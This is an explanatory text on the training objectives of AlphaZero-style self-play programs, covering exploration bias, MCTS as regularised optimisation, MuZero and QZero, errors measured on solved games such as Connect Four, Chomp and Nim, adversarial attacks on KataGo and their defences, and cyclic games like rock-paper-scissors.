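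Exploration adds another bias, and its size can be computed in the stone game from earlier, in which taking the last stone wins. Suppose both players know the right move in every position but choose the other legal move 10% of the time to explore. With three stones left, both moves lose, so they choose at random.

- With one stone left, the value is +1, since there is only one legal move.
- With two left, the player takes both 90% of the time and otherwise loses, so the value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
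- With three left, the opponent receives a pile worth 0.8 or a pile worth 1, so the value is −0.9.
- With four left, the right move gives 0.9 and the wrong one −0.8, so the value is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.73.

The exact value of four stones is +1. A network trained on these games would learn 0.73, and more games would only bring it closer to 0.73.

Old games bias the average too. AlphaGo Zero's store of 500,000 games covers twenty batches of 25,000, and weaker players may have produced the earlier ones. In the stone game, four stones are worth +0.25 under random play and +1 under perfect play. If half of the stored games came from random players and half from perfect players, the average outcome from four stones would be +0.625. The bias fades if the players stop improving and new games replace the old ones.

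Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, argue that the exploration bias matters because a program stops exploring when it plays in a tournament. The relevant value of a position is then its value when the program always chooses the most visited move, which z does not measure. They tested the problem in a corridor eight squares long. At each square the program can go up and finish with 0, go down and finish with −1, or continue to the right. Reaching the far end gives 0.1, so it is best to go right every time. But if exploration sends a player down on 2% of its moves, it reaches the end in only 85% of attempts and averages about −0.06. Going up then looks better, even though a player that does not explore would always reach the end by going right.

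Willemsen and colleagues changed only the value target. After each search, their version follows the most visited moves down the search tree to the last position and uses the network's estimate for that position as the target. After 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move, it was the only one of four versions that chose to go right in every square. It had reached square 7 of the corridor 540 times, against 14 for the version trained on z. The other two versions took their targets from averages inside the search tree, which still include the effects of the search's exploratory moves.

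In two real games, Connect Four and Breakthrough (a game with pawns, played here on a six-by-six board), the versions trained on the three new targets learned faster and finished stronger than the version trained on z, with little difference among the three. The researchers had chosen the exploration settings by trying them on the z version, so the comparison did not put z at a disadvantage. However, their algorithm draws every move of a training game at random from the visit shares, while AlphaGo Zero stops doing so after move 30, so the bias is probably smaller in AlphaGo Zero.

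The drawback of this remedy is that it replaces a real result with the network's own estimate (bootstrapping) unless the path through the search tree reaches the end of the game. Willemsen and colleagues point out that combining bootstrapping, a flexible network and data from another policy can make estimates diverge, and that training on z avoids this combination.

The search target also includes exploration, since every search spends some visits on moves just to test them. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, trained policies to favor moves with high value estimates from the search, rather than to match its visit counts. Across a range of board games, these policies were less random than policies trained on visit counts and at least as strong, with a clear advantage in some games. The policies were simple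 weighted sums of features, so the effect may differ in size in a large network.

### Would unlimited search remove the errors?

Errors in the network's estimates arguably do not matter in the long run. The bonus U for a move grows while the search visits other moves, so with unlimited simulations the search returns to every legal move again and again. Every line in its tree eventually reaches a finished game, whose value is set by the rules. Estimates for unfinished positions then make up a shrinking part of each average, and visits concentrate on the best moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) cites the mathematical result behind this argument, that such a search converges on the exact value in zero-sum games. On this view, the network only stores the results of earlier searches to save time, and the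 objective behind the whole system is the score the rules assign.

This is correct for unlimited search. It is also correct for an ordinary search in the stone game, because four stones allow only five different games and a few simulations cover them all. In chess, Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves in a position gives about 900 combinations of one move and one reply, more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations can visit. Except near the end of a game, almost every value in its search tree comes from the network.

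Even a limited search can play much better than the network that guides it. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. One reason, Silver and colleagues suggest in the AlphaZero paper, is that their search averages over many positions, so errors in individual estimates tend to cancel out. The standard search in chess programs takes maxima and minima instead, which can carry the largest error to the root of the search tree.

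How much averaging reduces the error depends on whether the errors are independent. If 100 estimates have independent errors of typical size 0.2, the error of their average is typically about 0.02. If the network overrates all 100 positions by 0.2 because it misjudges something they have in common, the average is also too high by 0.2. Researchers have found shared errors of this kind by testing self-play programs on solved games and against opponents built to exploit them.

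The argument can also rest on repeated training instead of a single long search. Near the end of a game, even a short search reaches positions that the rules score. The network learns those values, searches from slightly earlier positions use them, and correct values spread backwards. Samuel's stored positions similarly let a three-move search reach six moves ahead. But this works only for positions that the program keeps visiting. In Willemsen and colleagues' corridor, the version trained on z reached square 7 only 14 times in 40,000 games. It had learned to leave the corridor early, so it collected almost no evidence that leaving was a mistake. The convergence guarantee is for a search with unlimited time, but the training targets come from searches that stopped after 100, 800 or 1,600 simulations.

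### The search as an optimisation problem

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what these limited searches compute. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution of an explicit problem, which is to choose move probabilities y that maximise

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ_N KL(p, y).

The sum is the average search value under y. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the network's probabilities p and is zero when they are equal. The number λ_N sets the strength of the pull towards p. (It has nothing to do with the λ of temporal-difference learning.) For N simulations and |A| legal moves, it is

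λ_N = k√N / (|A| + N),

so for large N it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The solution is

y(a) = λ_N p(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A position with two moves shows how the pull weakens. The network gives the first move a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, but the search values are 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With k = 1, and with the search values held fixed, the solutions are:

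| Simulations | Strength of the pull, λ_N | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The network's earlier preference still strongly affects the target after four simulations but hardly affects it after 10,000. However, the values 0 and 0.5 also come largely from the network, through its estimates of positions deeper in the tree. More simulations reduce the influence of these estimates only where the search reaches finished games.

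Each search therefore has a definite objective, given the search values and the network's probabilities, but both change with the next network. Training is a long sequence of these problems, in which each solution helps define the next problem.

Grill and colleagues also found that visit shares are a crude approximation when simulations are few. Four visits can produce only a handful of different shares, and an unvisited move gets a share of zero. In a reduced version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, they instead computed the exact solution and used it for training, searching and playing. On the Atari video game Ms. Pac-Man, this improved play greatly with 5 simulations per move and only slightly with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. A limited search therefore adds error to the training target, separate from any error in the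 network's estimates.

### MuZero: searching in a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to determine the position after each simulated move, which moves are legal and whether the game is over. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not use them inside the search. One part of its network turns the present board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third returns move probabilities and a value. Training adjusts all three parts together so that, for up to five moves ahead, the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match those from real play. The hidden states do not have to correspond to board positions.

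MuZero still gets the list of legal moves from the real game at the start of each search. Deeper in the tree it may consider illegal moves, though it quickly learns to give them low probability. It can also search past the end of a game, because it uses the network's value even there, never the true score. The rules affect MuZero only through the real games, which supply the legal moves, observations and rewards.

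Even unlimited search in a learned model can at best find the model's exact values, which equal the game's exact values only if the model is right. In Go, MuZero's model was good enough that this didn't matter over the range tested. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and when Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for up to 10 seconds, its play kept improving as much as AlphaZero's did with the true rules. In Atari games, the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations per move, and longer searches made play slightly worse. They suggest that the learned model is less accurate in these games.

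MuZero's value targets differ between the two kinds of game. In Go, chess and shogi, the target is the final outcome, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last 30 minutes and pays rewards throughout, so MuZero adds up the rewards of the next n steps and then uses its own search value for everything after that:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1}u_{t+n} + γ^n ν_{t+n}.

Here u is the reward at each step, ν is the search value n steps later, and γ is the discount rate, 0.997. Suppose n is 3, the rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the search value is 5. The target is 0.997 + 0.991 × 5 = 5.95. If a later network gives a value of 7 for the same moment in the game, the target becomes 7.93, although the recorded rewards have not changed.

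A store of old games therefore contains old estimates as well as old moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a version, MuZero Reanalyze, that searches the positions in stored games again with the latest network, which gives fresh targets without new play. With 200 million frames of experience per game, its median score over 57 Atari games was 731% of a human tester's. The best earlier program they list with the same amount of experience reached 431%, but it did not search at all, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh targets. Searching again can correct a stale estimate or move preference, but it cannot determine how an old board game would have ended if better players had continued it.

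### A Go program that learns without search

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, removed the search from training altogether. Their program, QZero, has one network that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each move a in position s. It turns these values into move probabilities, with higher probabilities for higher values, and plays against itself by drawing moves from them. A move that ends the game has the final reward r as its target. For any other move the target is

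−Σ π(a′|s′) [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where s′ is the next position, a′ runs over the opponent's moves there, and π now stands for the program's own move probabilities. As in backward induction, the minus sign marks the opponent's turn. The term with α rewards each side for keeping its moves random, which encourages exploration. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the values on the right, as in the target networks described earlier.

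This is bootstrapping from one move to the next, and it failed in the way Samuel had feared. In all three attempts to start training this way from random parameters, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. The training loss stayed low, and the network never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage, in which the network first trains on the final results of games, +5 for a win and −5 for a loss. With this stage, training started successfully in all three attempts, and the program then switched to its own estimates. Three attempts of each kind is a small sample.

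QZero also differs from AlphaZero in what it stores. AlphaZero's records contain a search target and a game result, both of which depend on the players at the time. QZero's main records contain a position, a move, the reward and the next position, and these stay true whoever plays because they follow from the rules. The program recomputes the target each time it draws a record from its store of 150 million. Old records can still contain poor positions to learn from, and Liu and Wang halved the store partly because its contents were becoming stale.

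The reward itself is not simply winning. For a final score difference d, after the compensation that White receives for moving second, it is

r = sign(d) × (5 + 2 log₁₀(1 + |d|)).

The reward is about 5.35 for a win by half a point and about 8.0 for a win by 30.5 points. Liu and Wang added the margin so that the program would keep competing for points when the result was no longer in doubt. The margin can also change which move is best. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time, another wins by 30.5 points 80% of the time, and every loss is by 1.5 points. Ignoring the term for randomness, their average rewards are about 4.2 and 5.2, so the second move is better under this objective even though it wins less often. With AlphaZero's outcomes of +1, 0 and −1, the first move would be better.

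QZero trained for five months on seven graphics processors, whereas AlphaZero used more than 5,000 specialised chips. Without search, QZero settled at 5 dan on an online Go platform, a rank Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. That is close to AlphaGo without search, which they put at about 2,200, but well below the 3,055 that AlphaGo Zero's network reached alone. They had planned to reduce α towards zero as training converged, but QZero was still improving when they tested it, so they left α unchanged. Training therefore still rewarded random moves as well as the result.

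## Learned values tested on solved games and against hostile opponents

Elo ratings compare players with one another, so they cannot show how far any player is from perfect play. In a few games, a separate program can supply the exact values of positions, and researchers have used these values to grade self-play learners move by move. No such program exists for full-size Go, so researchers have trained opponents to find positions that a strong Go program misjudges.

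### How solvers and endgame tables find exact values

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used a Connect Four solver that searches forward from a position to the end of the game. It skips lines that cannot change the answer and stores positions it has already solved. It scores faster wins higher and faster losses lower.

A program builds a chess endgame table by backward induction. It lists every position with a given small set of pieces, marks the checkmates as losses for the side to move, and works back from them. The positions it cannot mark as won or lost are draws. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a player with such a table can look up any position the table covers and does not need to search.

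The programs that build these tables can have bugs, so Garrido Merchán tested his tables for two chess endgames. He compared the number of positions with the result of an independent computation, and the length of the longest forced win with a figure from a 1970 doctoral thesis.

A "solved" game does not always have a full table of exact values for its positions. A weak solution is a strategy that secures the best possible result from the starting position, while a strong solution covers every legal position. *Othello is Solved* (2023) gives a weak solution, found by searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. It does not provide a quick exact value for an arbitrary Othello position, which Boige and colleagues lacked. Researchers solved checkers, Samuel's game, in 2007, using a compressed database that Garrido Merchán puts at 237 gigabytes for 39 trillion positions.

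### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

One version of the program learned from self-play alone. For another, Kong and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the network's move probabilities towards the solver's best moves, and left the search and value targets unchanged. They trained each version three times, had the trained programs play 60 games against themselves, and compared the moves with the solver's. They also tested the programs on some positions reached by random moves.

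| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games with no mistake | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
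| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

In Chomp, the programs that learned from self-play alone made a mistake on their first move in all 120 games. On the larger board, only one of the 110 possible first moves wins. In Connect Four, where the first player wins by starting in the centre column, their first mistake came on average at about the second move. With the solver's answers, it came at about the sixth. Kong and colleagues' ICML abstract describes this as near-perfect play in Connect Four, which is too generous, because the program made a mistake in every game.

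However, the match rate is a strict measure, because it counts a move as a mistake if it wins more slowly or loses sooner than necessary. In one game that Kong and colleagues print, the first player opened in the second column from the right, which turned a won game into a lost one. Its next move only lost a little sooner than it had to, but the two mistakes count equally. Training was also short, at 14,000 games for each Connect Four run and 7,000 for Chomp, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero, so longer training might close part of the gap.

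On square Chomp boards, self-play alone found the winning moves, at least in the games that Kong and colleagues print. The first player can win on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answering each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. The printed games follow exactly this pattern. On a 9-by-10 board, the row and column have different lengths, so copying fails.

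Kong and colleagues also counted how often the result of a game contradicted the exact value. In Connect Four games from the self-play version, the solver scored 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them (14%). Training on such games gives the network a target of +1 for a position whose exact value is −1. Kong and colleagues see this as a way for early mistakes to corrupt later training.

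The programs with the solver's help played better but produced more of these contradictions. The rate was 17% in Connect Four and 14% on the smaller Chomp board, where self-play alone had produced 3%. The timing of the mistakes explains most of the Chomp figure. In the 26 games that contained a mistake, the first one came after about 12 correct moves, and by then the opponent had faced about six lost positions. If the opponent then won, that one mistake would give all six the wrong label. Across the 26 games, that makes about 156 positions, close to the 149 that Kong and colleagues counted.

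### Nim and the problem of parity

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. When only two equal piles remain, the player who moves second can always win by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other pile.

Piles of 1, 2 and 2 are therefore a win for the player to move, who takes the single match and leaves two equal piles. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are a loss. Removing a whole pile leaves two unequal piles, which the opponent makes equal. Any other move leaves two equal piles and a third pile, which the opponent removes.

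So one match decides who wins. The general rule is to write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move loses exactly when every count is even.

| Pile | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of ones in the column | 2 | 2 |

Replacing the pile of 3 with a second pile of 2 leaves a single 1 in the last column, so the loss becomes a win. A number's parity, meaning whether it is odd or even, is hard to judge from partial information. Suppose each pile holds one match or none, so the player to move wins if the total is odd. If one pile is hidden and equally likely to be full or empty, the other piles give no clue about who is winning. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning.

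In *Impartial Games* (2022; published version March 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on three sizes of Nim and compared them with the exact rule.

| Starting piles | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

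Accuracy here means predicting the right winner, so 50% is no better than guessing. With seven piles, the policy network also did little better than random at picking winning moves. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions kept rising for about 420 rounds of training, so someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that it was learning the game.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game towards positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in every legal position. The seven-pile program reached neither level, since it could not find any of the three winning first moves even with more than 4 million simulations.

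The five-pile program comes closer to being a champion but not an expert. From the starting position, its policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole pile of nine. But with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the last pile, and the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated the position after taking eight as bad for the program. The search still failed to settle on the winning move after more than 4 million simulations, over 1,000 times the number of positions in the game.

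According to the published visit shares, the winning move received about one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4 million. The network assigned it such a low probability that the search bonus rarely brought the search back to it. The guarantee for unlimited search still holds, but it was of no practical help, even in a game this small.

Zhou and Riis attribute the failures mainly to neural networks' difficulty with parity. Wrong labels, like those in the Connect Four games, make this difficulty worse. Zhou and Riis found in earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network learning parity to guessing.

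The researchers tested this explanation on the five-pile board. First, they replaced the network with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. The table for moves reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's accuracy, but the table for values did no better than the value network. Then they restored the network and changed the game, giving each player separate piles. The best strategy in this version is to take one match at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds.

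The lookup tables are the better evidence, because they change only how the program stores what it learns. The changed game removes parity but is also much easier, since one simple rule is always right. Neither test covers six or seven piles, where accuracy fell most, so the larger number of positions may also have contributed to the drop. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that a network designed to ignore the order of the piles might do better than theirs, which processed them as a sequence.

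### Leela Chess Zero

Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, on a pawn ending that works like a small game of Nim. Its policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search switched to it after examining three positions.

When few pieces remain, Leela can replace its estimates with exact values from endgame tables as it searches. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) tested the Leela and Stockfish of that time on a composed puzzle with a known forced checkmate. Stockfish found the mate in 15 moves after about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela had not found it after examining 60 million positions, and estimated its chance of winning after the correct first move at 4.9%.

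Of the positions that Leela examined, 92.5% followed a first move other than the correct one. When Maharaj and colleagues played the correct first move for it, Leela found the mate after examining 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's network could therefore guide the search through most of the solution, but not to the first move. This result comes from one puzzle, chosen for its difficulty, and dates from 2021, so it does not describe current versions.

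Researchers can also find errors in a program's learned evaluations without knowing a position's exact value. For example, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of a position and its mirror image. The two positions have the same exact value, so if the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. A more direct approach is to train an opponent that beats the program.

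### An attack that depended on the scoring rules

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, the adversary ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

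An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore started training it against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against the latest KataGo playing without search, but it lost to human amateurs. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary surrounded one corner and scattered stones elsewhere in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

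Whether it won depends on the scoring rules. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before scoring. The Tromp-Taylor rules used in computer Go leave dead stones on the board and count an empty area only if it borders stones of one colour.

In an invented example on the standard 361-point board, Black has a corner worth 60 points and 20 dead stones elsewhere. White has 60 stones, and the remaining 221 points are empty and border both colours. White receives 6.5 points for moving second.

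| | Dead stones stay | Dead stones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 |
| White | 60 + 6.5 = 66.5 | 60 + 20 + 221 + 6.5 = 307.5 |
| Winner | Black | White |

The same moves and final board give outcomes z of opposite sign under the two rule sets, so a value estimate of 99% for White would be sensible under one and absurd under the other.

In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics argued that the attack exploited a technicality and that KataGo had played as human users would want. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the rules used in these games. KataGo trains on several rule sets, and its network receives the current one as an input. Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style passing. They used KataGo's modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which removes dead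 stones only from areas that the owner could not lose even by passing every turn, and the areas in these games did not meet that condition.

KataGo therefore lost under rules that it had trained on. The critics had a better argument about how much this matters. One commenter pointed out that the network could have learned about this danger in training, but that such positions may have been too rare. A little search solves the problem, because two passes end the game. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack works up to about 8 simulations per move, far fewer than people normally use. These games show a gap in the network's knowledge, but they are weak evidence about KataGo as people use it.

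### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it could not pass until passing was safe. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second adversary against it, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and this one won in a different way.

This adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures the group. The captured stones leave the board during play, so the result does not depend on how the rules treat dead stones at the end. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unmodified KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

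People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The adversary still lost to amateurs, so it was not strong at Go in general.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

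That 99% was wrong as a forecast of games against this opponent. It might have been accurate for games against another copy of KataGo, the kind recorded in the training data, because a copy with the same blind spot would probably not try to capture the group. It might also have matched the exact value for part of the game, if KataGo could still have saved the group. No Go solver can determine when each position became lost, so we cannot tell from the games alone whether KataGo misjudged a lost position or correctly judged a winning one and then blundered.

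### Defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 simulations per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one of these, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but not new ones.

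| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones where it would then need to recapture one stone, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule makes illegal.

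The remaining defence changed the type of network. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board and so might have difficulty recognising a large loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional level but still lost to cyclic attacks. They suggest that self-play is a likely cause, since an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions gives the program little reason to explore groups that form loops. They did not train a comparable program without self-play to test this.

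These appear to be the most recent results on defending KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of more than 97%, and the website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the defences as helpful but incomplete. The defences did make some attacks harder. Another adversary, described on the site's page *Iterated adversarial training*, won 91.5% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move, but only 5% at 4,096.

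### Did the objective fail, or the learning?

Training can reach a low loss and still leave errors like these, because the loss is an average over the positions that self-play reaches. Suppose one position in 100,000 contains a doomed cyclic group, and the network predicts +1 where the outcome is −1. The squared error there is 4, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.00004 to the average. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a suggestion by KataGo's creator, David Wu, that Go programs struggle to judge cyclic groups, which are normally very rare. Such a network has achieved its objective if that objective is a low loss or good results against similar programs, but if it is perfect play, the training data did not represent it well enough.

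Rarity does not explain every failure. In the nine-round defence, KataGo trained on many cyclic attacks and their true results, but variations that look minor to a human still beat it. In Nim, lookup tables chose far better moves than the network after the same kind of training. The outcomes in these cases contained useful information that the network failed to generalise, so a different network might help, but it is not obvious that a different objective would. The targets are probably not the only problem in Connect Four either, because the program still made a mistake in every game when the solver's best moves were added as targets.

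A program can correct some of its errors by searching more. Extra search stopped the first attack on KataGo and cut another attack's win rate from 91.5% to 5%. The rules and the objective did not change, so those failures came from too little computation. In the five-pile Nim position and Leela's puzzle, millions of simulations were not enough, because the move probabilities the network had learned kept the search away from the right move.

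The payoff function is open to dispute only in the first KataGo attack. Each rule set defines its own payoff function, and KataGo trained on a mixture of rule sets. Better learning could have made it pass at the right time under each rule set, but could not have determined which rule set should decide the game.

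## Rock-paper-scissors and Stratego: when beating the previous version is not progress

KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, and the adversary beats KataGo. No ranking of the three agrees with all these results. If many policies in a game beat one another in cycles like this, a program that learns to beat its previous version may not be getting better at the game.

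Balduzzi and colleagues make the strongest case that self-play has no fixed objective, based on cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. A new objective with every new copy does no harm if a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, because every objective then leads in the same direction. In games with cycles, a policy can beat the latest version and still lose to an earlier one. Then "there is no longer a clear objective", because it is unclear which opponents the program should get stronger against.

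### Ratings and cycles

In a transitive game, the payoff is one player's rating minus the other's, J(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), so the rating f is a fixed objective even if the opponents keep changing. The Elo system makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the rating difference determines the chance of winning:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where α sets the scale. Under this assumption the higher-rated player is always the favourite, which rules out circles. But anyone can fit Elo ratings to any set of results, so a list of ratings is no evidence that the assumption holds.

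At the opposite extreme is a cyclic game, in which each policy's average payoff over all opponents is zero, so its wins against some are balanced by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, the payoff between two policies is the difference in their ratings, where a policy's rating is its average payoff against all policies. Subtracting these differences from the original payoffs leaves the cyclic part.

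Suppose a game has three policies, A, B and C. On average, A beats B by 0.8, B beats C by 0.8, and C beats A by 0.2. If we rate each policy by its average margin against all three, including a copy of itself, A gets 0.2, B gets 0 and C gets −0.2.

| Match | Payoff | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| B against C | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| C against A | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

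The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 0.6. A has the highest rating and C the lowest, yet C beats A. A learner that starts as C and always switches to the best reply to its latest version becomes B, then A, then C again.

The ratings also depend on which policies are counted. Adding a copy of C to the group lowers A's average to 0.1 and raises B's to 0.2, so B moves into first place although every policy plays as before. The theorem therefore gives a fixed rating to aim for only after someone has decided how much weight each policy gets.

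Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Dividing the coins 5-5-0 beats 4-3-3, which beats 8-1-1, which beats 5-5-0. Self-play did worse than three methods that keep a population of policies and train new ones against weighted mixtures of the old, but the comparison was between self-play's final policy and the other methods' whole populations. In Blotto, much of the gap came from discarding old versions. When the researchers kept every version that self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three methods there, though it still came last in a related game.

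### Replying to the last opponent, or to all of them

In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock and each new version is the best reply to the last, the versions play rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on forever. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth is identical to the first. A rating that went up with each of these wins would climb without limit.

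Under an older rule, fictitious play, a program plays the best reply to the average of all past play instead. Suppose it begins with rock and changes its move only when another would do strictly better against the record so far. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on. The table shows the record just before some of these changes.

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best average result against this mixture |
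|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 136 | 40% | 26% | 33% | 0.07 |
| 14,851 | 34.0% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 0.007 |

The average frequency of each move approaches one third, but the current move never settles. At the last point in the table, the program has just played rock 297 times in a row. Keeping only its latest policy would give a player that always chooses rock. This matters for neural networks because training normally keeps only the latest network.

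### A fixed goal that no training step measures

The last column of the table is the mixture's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a policy, beyond the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so

exploitability(v) = the largest value of J(w, v) over all opponents w.

Take a player who chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent has three pure replies:

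- Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, for an average of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.
- Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
- Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, for an average of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

No mix of these replies can score higher than the best one, so the exploitability is 0.3. Against a strategy that plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each, every reply averages zero, so that strategy's exploitability is zero.

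Exploitability gives cyclic games a clear objective. The payoff function is fixed, and the maximum covers every possible opponent, including those the program never met in training, so each policy has one exploitability value that never changes. A program can aim for the lowest value, and its strength is then measured against whichever opponent does best against it.

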